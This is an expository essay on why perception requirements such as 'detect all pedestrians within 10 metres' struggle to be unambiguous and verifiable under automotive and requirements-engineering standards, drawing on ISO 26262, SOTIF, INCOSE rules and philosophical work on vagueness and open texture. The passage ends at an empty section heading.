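# Unambiguous and verifiable requirements for vague perception classes such as pedestrian

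## Perception requirements and the standards they must meet

Requirements engineering involves working out what a system must do, writing this down as requirements, and updating them as the system changes. Someone later checks the finished system against each requirement. For automated vehicles, many requirements concern perception, meaning what the vehicle has to notice on and around the road. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (Salay and Czarnecki, 2018) gives the example "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres".

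Requirements engineers ask that a requirement be unambiguous, meaning that it can be interpreted in only one way, and verifiable, meaning that inspection, analysis, demonstration or test can show that the system fulfils it. The word "pedestrian" makes both difficult to achieve. Salay and Czarnecki argue that nobody can completely specify a requirement to detect pedestrians, because it is unclear which conditions are necessary and sufficient for something to be a pedestrian. By contrast, they think engineers could precisely specify "detect obstacles within 10 metres" and program it by hand, using radar, lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) and signal processing.

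### What a perception component does

A vehicle's perception component turns data from cameras, radar and lidar into statements about objects and surfaces. Many times a second, it typically outputs a list of boxes, each with a position and a class name such as "car" or "pedestrian". Other software uses this list to decide whether to brake or steer.

Instead of writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like, developers collect a large set of recordings in which human annotators draw a box around each pedestrian and attach the class name. A training procedure then adjusts the model to agree with these labels. Salay and Czarnecki argue that the labelled recordings cannot serve as the specification in place of the written requirement. A specification covers every input, whereas a training set is finite, may not represent what the vehicle will meet, and tends to contain few dangerous cases because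 those are rare on the road too. Agreement with the training set also cannot verify the model, since training produces that agreement by design, up to the limits of the model and the learning method.

The distance in the example depends on the driving function's operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, for which its developers designed it. Suppose a car needs half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared. It stops in about 10 metres from 33 km/h and about 19 metres from 50 km/h. A requirement that covers only the first 10 metres could therefore belong to a parking function or a slow shuttle, but would do little good on an ordinary city street. The ODD also determines whether the component has to cope with darkness or snow. Engineers can write all of this down and specify that the 10 metres run from the front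 bumper, not the camera, but these additions don't define "pedestrian".

### Who writes the sentence and who works from it

Carmakers seldom build perception alone. A carmaker, or OEM (original equipment manufacturer), buys whole systems such as perception sensors from tier-1 suppliers, which in turn buy parts such as embedded software from tier-2 suppliers. *RE for AI in Practice* (2025), an interview study of how companies manage annotation requirements, covered all three levels, including a tier-2 company that specialised in data annotation. The study piloted its questions with a tier-1 firm, to represent those who set annotation requirements, and a tier-2 firm, to represent those who produce the annotations.

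Several groups of people, often in different companies, interpret the word "pedestrian" and act on it. A requirements engineer at the carmaker or tier-1 supplier writes the requirement. Machine-learning engineers choose data and train a model to fulfil it. Annotators decide which figures get the label, and test engineers score the model against labels from the same source. An annotator who classifies a child on a scooter decides what the model must do for that image, and may never have seen the requirement.

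Practitioners report several problems with the handovers. Two interviewees in *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) had clients whose requirements were clear and precise but unachievable; in one case this became clear only when the client's data arrived and was too poor to meet them. Another participant described the difficulty of specifying annotation for outside partners. *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), which used group interviews with 19 participants, leaves open how partners can agree on measures of annotation quality and reports a trend away from the classic customer-supplier relationship towards joint development. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 16 practitioners and researchers between March and June 2025. They describe a "semantic drift" in which developers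 retrain or extend a model without updating the documented requirement, so the requirement no longer matches the model, while verification falls behind. These small interview studies are good evidence that such problems occur, but not of how often.

### The V-model

Car developers use the V-model to get from intention to tested software. It is the reference process in *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1* (2018), the first part of the ISO 26262 series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Engineers work down the left arm of the V, refining each level of requirements into a more detailed one, and build the software at the bottom. Testers work up the right arm, checking the result against the requirements at the same height on the left. They test single units first, then the units put together, and finally the whole vehicle.

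As Salay and Czarnecki describe the safety part of this process, it starts with an analysis of hazards. A hazard is a state or event that can lead to a crash, such as following another car too closely. For each hazard the engineers set a safety goal at the level of the vehicle, refine the goal into functional requirements, refine those into technical requirements, and end with requirements on hardware and software. The report by Salay and Czarnecki contains only the lowest sentence of the chain for the pedestrian example. One plausible way down to it is this:

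| Level | Possible wording | Matching check |
|---|---|---|
| Safety goal | While driving itself, the vehicle shall not hit a pedestrian | Trials with the whole vehicle |
| Functional requirement | The vehicle shall stop for any pedestrian in its path | Tests of the driving function on a track or in simulation |
| Technical requirement | The perception component shall send the braking function the position of every pedestrian within 10 metres | Tests of sensors, perception and brakes together |
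| Software requirement | Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres | Tests of the trained model on labelled recordings |

Requirements specify distances, interfaces and responsibilities more exactly at each lower level, but the word "pedestrian" stays the same at all four levels. Its vagueness does little harm at the top level, where everyone involved knows the purpose of the goal. At the bottom level, the model has to decide whether to output the class name for each figure in each image, and a tester has to mark each output right or wrong.

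The chain also assumes a separate component to which the software requirement can apply. Salay and Czarnecki exclude "end-to-end" systems, in which one model maps sensor data directly to steering and braking. Saeeda and Abraham's interviewees describe a move towards such systems, which makes this exclusion matter more now than it did in 2018.

The process ends with the safety case, a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe. The argument links the hazards to goals, requirements and finally test results. Engineers assign each hazard an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (least stringent) to D (most stringent), and apply it to the resulting requirements. The ASIL determines how much rigour each step needs.

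All this works only if each level is definite enough to check the next one against. Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much is lost without a specification. They took the 83 software methods that ISO 26262 recommended in its 2011 edition, counted a "highly recommended" method twice as heavily as a "recommended" one, and averaged over the four ASILs. Without a specification, about half of the methods remain usable (50% for verification, 52% for testing), assuming that people can read and understand the implementation. With a neural network they mostly cannot. If the implementation is unreadable but has a specification, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do. A pedestrian detector is unreadable and also lacks a specification, so it must score worse than in either case. The scores depend on the two researchers' judgement of what each method requires,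 so they are best treated as rough estimates.

### The four documents

The two quality criteria come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, the general standard on requirements engineering, published jointly by ISO, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the engineers' association IEEE. It applies to man-made systems of any size and sets out the processes for producing requirements and the contents of the resulting documents. The current second edition, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering — Life cycle processes — Requirements engineering* (2018), dates from November 2018. The three bodies marked it for revision in February 2026, and a third edition is at the committee draft stage.

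ISO 26262 deals with functional safety, the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error, but not how well a fault-free system does its job. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 6* (2018), which covers software, expressly excludes "nominal performance". The second edition of the series dates from December 2018, and ISO confirmed the software part in 2024. Work on the next edition has begun, and comments on a working draft of its vocabulary closed in March 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute's entry for ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*.

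A detector can miss a pedestrian in low sun even when its hardware and software work as designed. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), covers such hazards, which arise without any fault. ISO (2022) traces them to insufficiencies of specification and of performance. It lists the inability to perceive the environment correctly first among its example causes, and notes that such causes are especially relevant to systems that use machine learning. The first full edition appeared in June 2022, replacing a preliminary version from 2019 and extending the scope to all levels of driving automation. A successor reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

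ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (December 2024), is the newest of the four. This "publicly available specification" (PAS), a type of document ISO can issue before a full International Standard is ready, adapts ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to vehicle systems that contain AI. The committee concedes that the applications are too varied, and the technology changes too quickly, for it to set detailed process or product requirements that would make the remaining risk acceptably low. Much of the document is therefore guidance on how a project can build its own "assurance argument", which is close to what other authors call a safety case.

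ISO has decided to replace this text. It marked the document for revision in February 2026, and two projects for a revised PAS then lapsed. In October 2026 the committee registered the first two parts of a multi-part International Standard under the same number. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* covers definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* covers general requirements. Neither has a published draft, so the 2024 document remains the one to work with.

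### The question

In a survey of pedestrian-safety rules, *PCICF* (2025) recounts an example from ISO 21448 in which a detection algorithm ignores an approaching person on a skateboard because they move faster than the walking pedestrians in the training data. Nothing in the car has broken, so ISO 26262 offers little help. Whether the component has violated the requirement "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" depends on whether a person on a skateboard is a pedestrian. One engineer may count the skateboarder as a person on foot. Another may point out that the project's annotators group skateboarders with cyclists, so the detector did what its labels taught it. The requirement's wording doesn't settle the disagreement, and the skateboarder is in the same danger either way.

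A requirement to detect pedestrians may fail to be unambiguous and verifiable because it was written carelessly or because it rests on an everyday category word. Careless wording is easy to fix by adding a definition, after which the V-model works as before. If the problem is the kind of word, no definition will remove it entirely, and the engineers may have only a partial specification, which constrains the model's outputs without determining all of them. They would then have to show that the vehicle is acceptably safe even though nobody can say, for every figure on the road, whether the component was supposed to detect it.

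## What ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148 means by unambiguous and verifiable

ISO/IEC/IEEE define a requirement as a statement that expresses a need together with its constraints and conditions. A note adds that it does so in a "very specific, precise and unambiguous manner". Read literally, this means that an ambiguous requirement is not a requirement. A column in Communications of the ACM criticises a similar definition for confusing what a requirement is with what a good one should be. The criticism seems right, since "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" is plainly a requirement that a supplier can sign a contract to fulfil. Clause 5.2 of the standard covers the quality of requirements in three lists: characteristics of a single requirement, characteristics of a set, and kinds of wording to avoid.

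### The two lists of characteristics

Clause 5.2.5 lists nine characteristics of a single requirement, which *Leveraging LLMs for the Quality Assurance of Software Requirements* (2024) summarises in a table. In content, the requirement has to be necessary, represent the underlying need correctly, and be achievable for the project at an acceptable risk (feasible). In form, it should cover only one thing (singular), follow an approved template (conforming), and stay at the right level of detail without dictating the implementation (appropriate). The remaining three characteristics, unambiguous, verifiable, and complete, matter most for the word "pedestrian". A complete requirement contains all the information a reader needs to understand it.

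The standard also uses the term "requirements verification" for a separate activity, reviewing the requirements themselves to confirm that they are well-formed. A requirement can pass this review, with every reader content with its wording, before anyone has worked out how to check that the finished car meets it.

Clause 5.2.6 adds five characteristics for a set of requirements. The set should be complete, consistent, feasible, comprehensible and able to be validated. A set can be validated if people can show that a system built to it would meet the original needs.

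"Complete" is the loosest of these terms. IEEE 830, the *Recommended Practice for Software Requirements Specifications* (1998), used it much more strictly, requiring a complete specification to define the software's response to every realizable class of input, including invalid input, in every realizable class of situation. Salay and Czarnecki use the word in close to this sense when they deny that anyone can completely specify pedestrian detection. A reader can understand "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" and still not know how the software should respond to a person on a skateboard.

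### One interpretation, for whom?

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), the first edition of 29148, merged IEEE 830 with several other documents. Under IEEE 830, a specification was unambiguous "if, and only if" every requirement in it had a single interpretation, and a requirement was verifiable only if a person or machine could check it by some finite, cost-effective process. IEEE also linked the two criteria, because an ambiguous requirement generally cannot be verified.

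The International Council on Systems Engineering (INCOSE) words the first criterion differently. Under its *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), a requirement must be open to only one interpretation "by all intended audiences". IEEE 830 had already advised that the specification be unambiguous both to the people who write it and to those who use it, and warned that these groups often have different backgrounds. But INCOSE makes the readers part of the criterion itself.

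A project can't survey every possible reading of a requirement, but it can investigate ambiguity by giving the requirement to its own engineers, annotators and testers and comparing what they do with it. The result depends on the audience. The same sentence may be unambiguous inside one supplier, where everyone has worked from the same labelling guide for years, and ambiguous once a carmaker in another country adopts it. The larger the audience, the harder the criterion is to meet. ISO/IEC/IEEE's definition of a stakeholder includes developers, suppliers, maintainers and regulatory bodies, so a project that takes its audience from that definition has to consider readers outside its own team.

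There is a trap here. Suppose five engineers read the requirement and all five explain "pedestrian" as "a person on foot". They agree on the interpretation, and the requirement seems to pass. If someone then shows them photographs of a skateboarder, a man pushing a bicycle and a child in a pushchair, they may well give different answers. Asking readers to paraphrase a requirement therefore tests much less than asking them to apply it. (Whether this disagreement counts as ambiguity in the strict sense is a question about vagueness, which needs its own treatment.)

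INCOSE similarly changes the criterion for verifiability. Someone must be able to verify the requirement "to the approving authority's satisfaction". IEEE 830 required only that a suitable checking process exist, whereas INCOSE lets a particular body decide how much checking is enough. A carmaker could accept a supplier's score on an agreed set of recordings as proof, and the requirement would then be verifiable between those two companies, even if the score doesn't predict performance on streets the recordings don't cover.

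### The words to avoid

Clause 5.2.7 lists kinds of wording that make requirements hard to verify or open to several readings. *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells* (2016) turned each kind in the 2011 edition into a "smell", an automatically detectable sign of a possible defect:

| Kind of wording | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Words without an objective meaning | "user friendly" |
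| Ambiguous adverbs and adjectives | Unspecific qualifiers | "significant", "almost always" |
| Loopholes | Phrases that weaken the obligation | "as far as possible" |
| Open-ended, non-verifiable terms | Phrases that leave the developer a choice | "sufficient accuracy" |
| Superlatives | Comparison with all other systems | "highest resolution" |
| Comparatives | Comparison with particular systems or an earlier state | "more exact" |
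| Negative statements | Capabilities the system will not provide | "must not sign off users" |
| Vague pronouns | Pronouns with an unclear reference | "which" |
| Incomplete references | Sources a reader cannot trace | a title with no location |

None of the items on the list covers nouns that name a category of things. Most cover qualifiers, and the rest cover pronouns, negations and citations. In "the vehicle shall brake fast for pedestrians", a reviewer using the list would question "fast" and ask for a deceleration in metres per second squared, but would have no reason to question "pedestrians".

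Later work has extended the list without closing this gap. *Natural Language Requirements Testability Measurement Based on Requirement Smells* (2024) adds "polysemy" (having several meanings) and "uncertain verbs". Polysemy comes closest to a test for nouns, but it doesn't capture the trouble with "pedestrian" in a traffic requirement, where engineers are unlikely to confuse the word with its other sense, "dull".

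The word lists also flag wording that isn't a problem. According to *Rapid quality assurance with Requirements Smells*, Krisch and Houdek showed practitioners the findings of a detector for "weak words", and on average only 12% were real problems. Gleich and colleagues asked people to highlight ambiguities in requirement sentences. Only 34% of their tool's findings matched what people had highlighted, against 97% when they scored the tool mostly by written guidelines. So a tool can follow the guidelines closely and still agree poorly with readers about which sentences are ambiguous. This is one reason the 2016 paper treats a smell only as a reason to recheck the requirement, and leaves the decision to a reviewer who knows the context.

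INCOSE's 42 rules come closer to addressing the problem. Rule 7 covers vague qualifiers such as "several", "adequate" and "reasonable". Rule 4 is to define every term in a glossary or data dictionary, and Rule 22 is to list the members of a set explicitly instead of using a group noun. A reviewer applying either of these last two rules would have to question the term "pedestrians".

### Four ways to verify

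INCOSE's *Writing Good Requirements* (2021), which was already on the society's website by 2001, lists the four methods of verification, with "examination" in place of "inspection". Each method can contribute something to the example.

Inspection means looking at the product or its documents without running anything. An engineer can confirm that the camera has a clear view of the ground in front of the bumper and that the test recordings include rain. But the engineer would learn almost nothing from reading the network's parameters about which human figures it will detect.

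Analysis means calculation or modelling. A child one metre tall, standing 10 metres away, spans about 5.7 degrees of the camera's view. If the camera records 20 pixels per degree, the child is about 114 pixels tall in the image, so an engineer can rule out the camera's resolution as an obstacle.

A demonstration shows the system working, with little or no measurement. The team might drive slowly towards a dummy and watch for a box on the screen. Nobody argues about whether the dummy represents a pedestrian, because the team has picked a clear case.

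Testing is the only verification method that has to deal with figures the team did not pick for their clarity. In a test, engineers run the component under controlled conditions and compare its output with expected results. The tester needs an expected result for every figure in the recordings, so someone has to decide whether each one is a pedestrian.

The word "all" also makes a requirement hard to verify, because one missed pedestrian proves that the component violates the requirement, but no number of successes proves that it fulfils it. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) makes the general point that, for most requirements, testing shows satisfaction only in specific instances. IEEE 830 was not entirely consistent on this. It gave "shall never enter an infinite loop" as an example of a requirement nobody can verify, yet accepted a response time that the program meets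 "100% of the time" as verifiable because it uses concrete, measurable terms. Under INCOSE's stricter Rule 26, writers should avoid unachievable absolutes, including "100% reliability", "all" and "every".

### The example, characteristic by characteristic

The table applies both lists to "detect all pedestrians within 10 metres". The last column gives the wording that causes each failure or doubt. The verdicts on the set assume that it also contains the other requirements for the same vehicle.

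| Characteristic | Verdict | Reason | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary | Passes | It serves the goal of not hitting people | |
| Appropriate | Passes | It leaves the choice of sensors and model open | |
| Singular | Passes | It asks for one capability | |
| Feasible | Fails | No detector finds every pedestrian in any weather and light | "all"; no conditions |
| Conforming | Fails | It lacks a subject, "shall" and a condition | No conditions; sentence form |
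| Complete | Fails | A reader can't tell when it applies or whom it covers | No conditions; "pedestrian" |
| Unambiguous | Fails | Engineers and annotators may classify a skateboarder differently | "pedestrian" |
| Verifiable | Fails | Tests can't prove "all", and some figures have no agreed expected result | "all"; "pedestrian" |
| Correct | Doubtful | The need is to protect people, some of whom may not count as pedestrians | "pedestrian" |
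| Set: complete | Depends | A second requirement on obstacles could cover the figures this one misses | "pedestrian" |
| Set: consistent | Doubtful | Another requirement may class the same person as a cyclist | "pedestrian" |
| Set: feasible | Fails | One impossible member makes the whole set impossible | "all"; no conditions |
| Set: comprehensible | Passes | The sentence's role in the vehicle is clear | |
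| Set: able to be validated | Passes | Trials can show whether the vehicle avoids people, whatever they are called | |

The verdict on conformity is based on the standard's sentence patterns. *ReqBrain* (2025), which trains a language model to write requirements, reproduces two of them. The longer pattern has slots for a condition, a subject, an action, an object and a constraint. The example fills only the action, object and constraint slots.

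Leaving the condition slot empty has practical consequences. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) tested a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Over 25 runs in fixed weather, with varying pedestrians, clothing and locations, the detector was unreliable for both adults and children. In 50% fog, with five runs for each type of pedestrian, it consistently missed the children and sometimes detected the adults late. Five runs are too few to estimate a failure rate. But a child in fog is clearly a pedestrian, so the requirement fails here because it doesn't mention fog, not because "pedestrian" is vague.

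### Conditions, units, tolerances and a glossary

The standard remedies deal with most of the failures in the table. A writer who follows INCOSE's rules would state conditions explicitly (Rule 27), give each quantity a range of values (Rule 33) and set a measurable target (Rule 34). The writer would also replace "all" with "each" (Rule 32). This matters more than it seems to, because a supplier might claim that one large box around a crowd detects "all" the people in it, but not that it detects each of them. A repaired version might read:

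> In daylight or under street lighting, in rain of up to 5 mm per hour and at vehicle speeds of up to 30 km/h, the perception component shall report each pedestrian who comes within 10.0 ± 0.3 metres of the front bumper, no later than 0.2 seconds after that moment, with a miss rate below 1 in 1,000.

The numbers are illustrative, but they let a test engineer plan a test. If the component missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and encounters were independent, the chance of 3,000 encounters without a miss would be 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A run of 3,000 encounters without a miss would therefore give the team 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below the limit.

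"Pedestrian" is now the only word in the sentence without a unit, a tolerance or a condition, and its meaning can decide the result. If one of the 3,000 figures is a skateboarder whom the component missed, the run has no misses only if skateboarders don't count as pedestrians. The tighter the numerical target, the fewer disputed figures it takes to change the result.

The usual remedy for ambiguous words is a glossary. IEEE 830 recommended an entry for any term that could have several meanings. ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2017), the standards bodies' shared vocabulary, defines "unambiguous" to mean that the terms should permit a single interpretation, "aided, if necessary, by a definition". A glossary entry settles which of several meanings the writer intended, but it may not settle where the boundary of that meaning lies.

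Formal notation has the same limit. Naumcheva, Ebersold and colleagues (2025), in *UOOR*, argue that the only way to avoid ambiguity is to introduce some formality, and they write requirements as logical conditions in a programming language. One example is that a library patron can reserve no more than five books. Engineers could write the pedestrian requirement the same way: for every object x, if x is a pedestrian and x is within 10 metres, then the component reports x. The logic is exact. But library software can look up who is a patron because the library decides this and keeps a record. There is no such record for pedestrians, so someone still has to say which objects satisfy "x is a pedestrian".

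### How strict the criteria are

The definitions are worded as yes-or-no criteria. IEEE 830 used "if, and only if", and INCOSE asks for exactly one interpretation. Some researchers also apply them this way. For example, *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models judge requirements, instructs the models to mark each criterion as violated or not violated.

If the criterion of one interpretation is applied absolutely, nearly every requirement in industry fails, and a reviewer learns nothing specific from the failure of "pedestrian". IEEE itself described natural language as inherently ambiguous, and Naumcheva and colleagues cite a survey in which only 6% of projects used formal notations. Other parts of the same documents treat quality as a matter of degree. Feasibility allows for acceptable risk, and INCOSE calls a requirement complete when it "sufficiently" describes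 what is needed. ISO/IEC/IEEE note that verifiability "is enhanced when the requirement is measurable", which makes sense only if a requirement can be more or less verifiable. Naumcheva and colleagues complain that the standard offers little other guidance on how to achieve verifiability.

A sensible approach is to treat the criteria as ideals and report where and how far a requirement falls short of them. "Unambiguous for adults walking on a pavement, disputed for people on small wheels" is more useful to a safety engineer than "fails". Such a report also distinguishes "pedestrian" from a word like "user-friendly", on which two reviewers may disagree about almost any product.

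Projects are not obliged to go that far. Teams declare their own conformance to 29148, and Modern Requirements, a vendor of requirements software, describes the standard as not certifiable. Under the 2011 edition, a team could claim conformance to the process provisions, the document provisions, or both. The characteristics and the language criteria belonged to the process provisions, so a team that claimed conformance only for its documents had not promised to meet them. The 2018 edition keeps the same headings in its conformance clause and the same four subclauses on how to construct and word requirements.

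Even when a team claims full conformance, its own reviewers judge whether each requirement has the standard's characteristics, such as being unambiguous and verifiable. If the glossary defines a pedestrian as "a person on foot" and no reviewer asks whether that includes someone on a skateboard, the team can declare in good faith that the requirement is unambiguous. Disagreement would then surface later, probably when an annotator has to label a skateboarder.

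## How vagueness differs from ambiguity and open texture

Two annotators who disagree about whether a skateboarder is a pedestrian may be using the word in different senses, or they may agree on the sense but disagree about where it stops applying. It may also be that the writers of the labelling guide never considered skateboards. Each cause needs a different response from the project.

### Five ways a word can leave a case unsettled

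A word is ambiguous if it has two or more distinct meanings. To a British engineer "pavement" means the path beside the road, and to an American it means the hard surface of the road itself. If a requirement lists pavement among the surfaces a vehicle may use, the two engineers will build cars that drive in different places. Sentences can be ambiguous too. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" almost certainly concerns pedestrians less than 10 metres away, but it could also mean that the vehicle may travel up to 10 metres before it detects them. *From Contract Drafting to Software Specification* (Berry, Kamsties and Krieger, 2003) calls this an attachment ambiguity, because "within 10 metres" can attach to either "pedestrians" or "detect".

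According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the standard definition of a vague word is one that has borderline cases. "Close to the kerb" has one meaning, but someone standing 80 centimetres away is neither clearly close to the kerb nor clearly not. Measuring the distance more exactly would not settle whether the phrase applies. The borderline region has no sharp edges either, so people can also disagree about which cases are borderline. According to Gervasi, Ferrari and colleagues in *Ambiguity in Requirements Engineering*, an ambiguous requirement gives an engineer a short list of interpretations to build from, while a vague one gives a continuous range.

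A general word covers several kinds of thing without distinguishing them. "Pedestrian" covers people walking towards the car and people walking away from it, just as "cousin", Berry and colleagues' example, covers men and women. A woman with her back to the car is clearly a pedestrian, and a writer who needs to specify the direction can add it. Because the word is general, test engineers need recordings of people facing each way.

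Whether a word such as "slow" applies can depend on context. A van doing 40 km/h is slow on a motorway and fast in a car park. If the writer adds "for a motorway", readers know what to compare the van with, although a lorry doing 75 km/h may still be a borderline case. Context also includes the purpose of the classification. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, point out that recipes group tomatoes with lettuce, whereas for biology it makes more sense to group them with oranges.

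Finally, a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the object would settle whether the word applies. For example, a person in a powered suit who runs along the road at 40 km/h fits the definition "a person on foot", but its writer was assuming that people on foot move at human speeds. Shapiro and Roberts observe that open texture often becomes visible when such an assumption fails. Their example, taken from a dictionary of philosophy, is "mother", which caused little trouble until technology allowed one woman to provide the egg and another to carry the child. "Pedestrian" could have open texture even if everyone now on the road were easy to classify.

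### Eight hard cases

Perception components usually report both objects and drivable space, the area of ground on which the vehicle can drive, so the table applies the five distinctions to six figures and two surfaces. The verdicts are inferences from the definitions, not findings from a study. Some cases show more than one defect.

| Case | Main defect | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair user | Ambiguity | In a narrow sense a pedestrian walks; in a broader sense it is anyone moving along the pavement at walking pace |
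| Person pushing a bicycle | Dependence on context | For braking they are a person on foot; for predicting speed they are someone who may ride off |
| Person half out of a parked car | Vagueness | No particular moment turns an occupant into a pedestrian |
| Person lying in the road | Ambiguity | "Pedestrian" can describe what someone is doing now or how they were travelling |
| Shop-window mannequin | None in the word | It is clearly not a pedestrian, but it looks like one |
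| Statue | None in the word | It is clearly not a pedestrian, but the vehicle must not hit it |
| Low kerb | Vagueness | Between a 2 cm lip and a 15 cm step, no exact height makes the ground undrivable |
| Firm grass verge | Ambiguity | "Drivable" can mean that a car is able to drive there or that traffic rules permit it |

Calling the person lying in the road a pedestrian involves what Berry and colleagues call behaviour-versus-disposition ambiguity. "This is a fast car" can describe the car's present speed or the speed it can reach. Similarly, someone who was walking and has collapsed is a pedestrian by mode of travel but not by present behaviour. A motorcyclist thrown from the saddle is a pedestrian in neither sense, yet may be lying in the same place and look much the same in the camera image. Choosing either sense therefore removes the ambiguity but still leaves some people on the ground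 unprotected.

The mannequin and the statue point to a gap in the requirement, which states what the component must detect but not whether it may also report things that aren't pedestrians. Gervasi and colleagues call such missing information "absence" and treat it separately from ambiguity. Whether the component should report such things also depends on context. On a test track, engineers want the detector to report a dummy, even though it is no more human than the mannequin.

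Whether the low kerb is drivable depends partly on the car, since an off-road vehicle can climb a step that would damage a sports car. But even if the engineers name the exact model and speed, there will be heights that the car can climb with some risk to the tyres, and they can't tell from the word "drivable" how much risk is too much.

### Waismann's argument about verification

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced open texture in his paper *Verifiability* (1945). His German term meant "porosity of concepts", and William Kneale suggested the English one. Waismann was arguing against the view that the meaning of a statement is the method of verifying it, and in particular against the claim that any statement about a physical object can be translated without loss into statements about sense experience. If that claim were right, "there is a cat next door" would be equivalent to some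 list of experiences, and anyone who had them all would have proved that the cat was there.

Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, traces the impossibility of complete verification to incomplete definitions, and those to incomplete descriptions. With Waismann's cat, the argument runs like this:

1. Someone goes next door, sees the cat, strokes it and hears it purr.
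2. The creature could still grow to a gigantic size later, or come back to life after dying. The observer would then not know whether to call it an extraordinary cat or a new species.
3. The observer need not have made a mistake. Nobody has defined "cat" in a way that settles such cases. In Waismann's words, "most of our empirical concepts are not delimited in all possible directions".
4. Nobody could settle all such cases beforehand, because it is always possible to add another detail to the description of a real thing, and any new detail might matter.
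5. So no finite list of checks is equivalent to the statement, and nobody can verify it conclusively.

Margalit adds in *Open Texture* that, because such statements cannot be conclusively verified, complete verifiability is not an adequate test of whether a statement is meaningful.

The fourth step of the argument is the most open to challenge. Waismann also used gold as an example, imagining a metal that passed every chemical test for gold but emitted a new kind of radiation. Many philosophers now reply that "gold" names a natural kind, whose boundaries scientists discover, and that atomic number determines whether the metal is gold. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on this. The reply is little help with "pedestrian", since no discovery about skateboards will reveal whether their riders are pedestrians, and someone has to decide.

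*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* (2025) objects that Waismann doesn't adequately separate semantic points, which concern what words mean, from epistemic points, which concern what people can know. At dusk, a dark shape by a parked van may be a person or a bin, and this doubt is epistemic because better light would settle it. Whether a driver with one leg out of the door is a pedestrian is a semantic question, which better light would not settle. The mannequin also raises an epistemic doubt, since a test engineer can remove it by walking up to the window.

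### What the argument means for engineering checks

Engineers can verify a requirement despite Waismann's conclusion, because verification does not require ruling out every imaginable surprise. Cats do not grow to gigantic sizes, and a supplier testing a walking-pace shuttle on a hospital site can ignore most of the strange things a figure might turn out to be. Ogleznev notes that a description can be complete in one context even though there is always another in which it is not. Engineers fix such a context when they define an operational design domain, although new things can still turn up in it.

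Open texture does mean that nobody should treat a glossary entry as final. Ogleznev discusses a well-known example from legal philosophy, a rule that bans vehicles from a park. One proposed definition of "vehicle" describes a mechanical device that carries people or goods, makes noise and pollutes the air. An electric car is quiet and has no exhaust, so it nearly falls outside the definition, though everyone would call it a vehicle. Waismann called definitions of open-textured words "always corrigible or emendable". A perception project therefore needs someone who keeps looking for new kinds of road user and has the authority to change the definition. According to Shapiro and Roberts, a community facing a new case can decide it one way or the other, let the word acquire two uses, or coin new terms. Two uses would be the worst outcome for a requirement, since they would turn open texture into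 ambiguity.

The argument from open texture seems to apply to "obstacle" as well as to "pedestrian". Waismann attributed open texture to most empirical concepts, though not all, and the fact that engineers could be unsure whether a dense cloud of drones counts as an obstacle suggests that "obstacle" is not an exception. So the argument cannot explain why Salay and Czarnecki think that engineers can specify obstacle detection but not pedestrian detection. A better explanation is that doubtful cases of "pedestrian" turn up on ordinary streets every day, while doubtful cases of "obstacle" are rare.

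The requirement "detect all pedestrians" is difficult to verify for two separate reasons, one of which also occurs in mathematics. Goldbach's conjecture states that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Its terms are exact, but nobody can verify it by checking numbers one at a time, because there are infinitely many. Waismann used it to show that verification can be incomplete even without open texture. The word "all" in the requirement causes the same kind of difficulty. The writer can deal with it by setting a miss rate, but the word "pedestrian" would still be open-textured.

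### A driver gets out of a car

Waismann distinguished vagueness from open texture on the grounds that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture. Vagueness has its own puzzle, the sorites paradox (from the Greek for "heap"), which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science attributes to Eubulides of Miletus. If ten thousand grains make a heap, and taking one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, then repeating the step leads to the absurd conclusion that a single grain is a heap.

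The same argument works for a driver getting out of a parked car. Suppose this takes four seconds and a camera records 25 frames a second, so there are 100 frames. In frame 1 the driver is sitting in the car with the door open, and in frame 100 the driver is standing in the road.

1. Frame 100 shows a pedestrian.
2. If any frame shows a pedestrian, so does the frame before it, since the driver has moved only slightly in 40 milliseconds.
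3. Therefore, after 99 steps, frame 1 shows a pedestrian.

The conclusion is false, but rejecting the second premise seems to mean picking two nearly identical frames and claiming that the driver became a pedestrian between them.

Classifiers typically give each class a score and then apply a threshold, so a detector may report a pedestrian at frame 58 but not at frame 57. The encyclopedia notes that the choice of threshold depends partly on utility, meaning how bad each kind of error would be. Whoever tunes the threshold therefore sets a boundary for "pedestrian" that the requirement doesn't specify.

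The position of the line can matter a great deal. Suppose people would accept either answer for the 30 frames from 36 to 65. Those frames last 1.2 seconds, in which a car at 33 km/h covers 11 metres, more than the whole distance in the requirement. Two detectors could agree on every clear case and still warn the braking software a stopping distance apart.

### Three theories and "only one interpretation"

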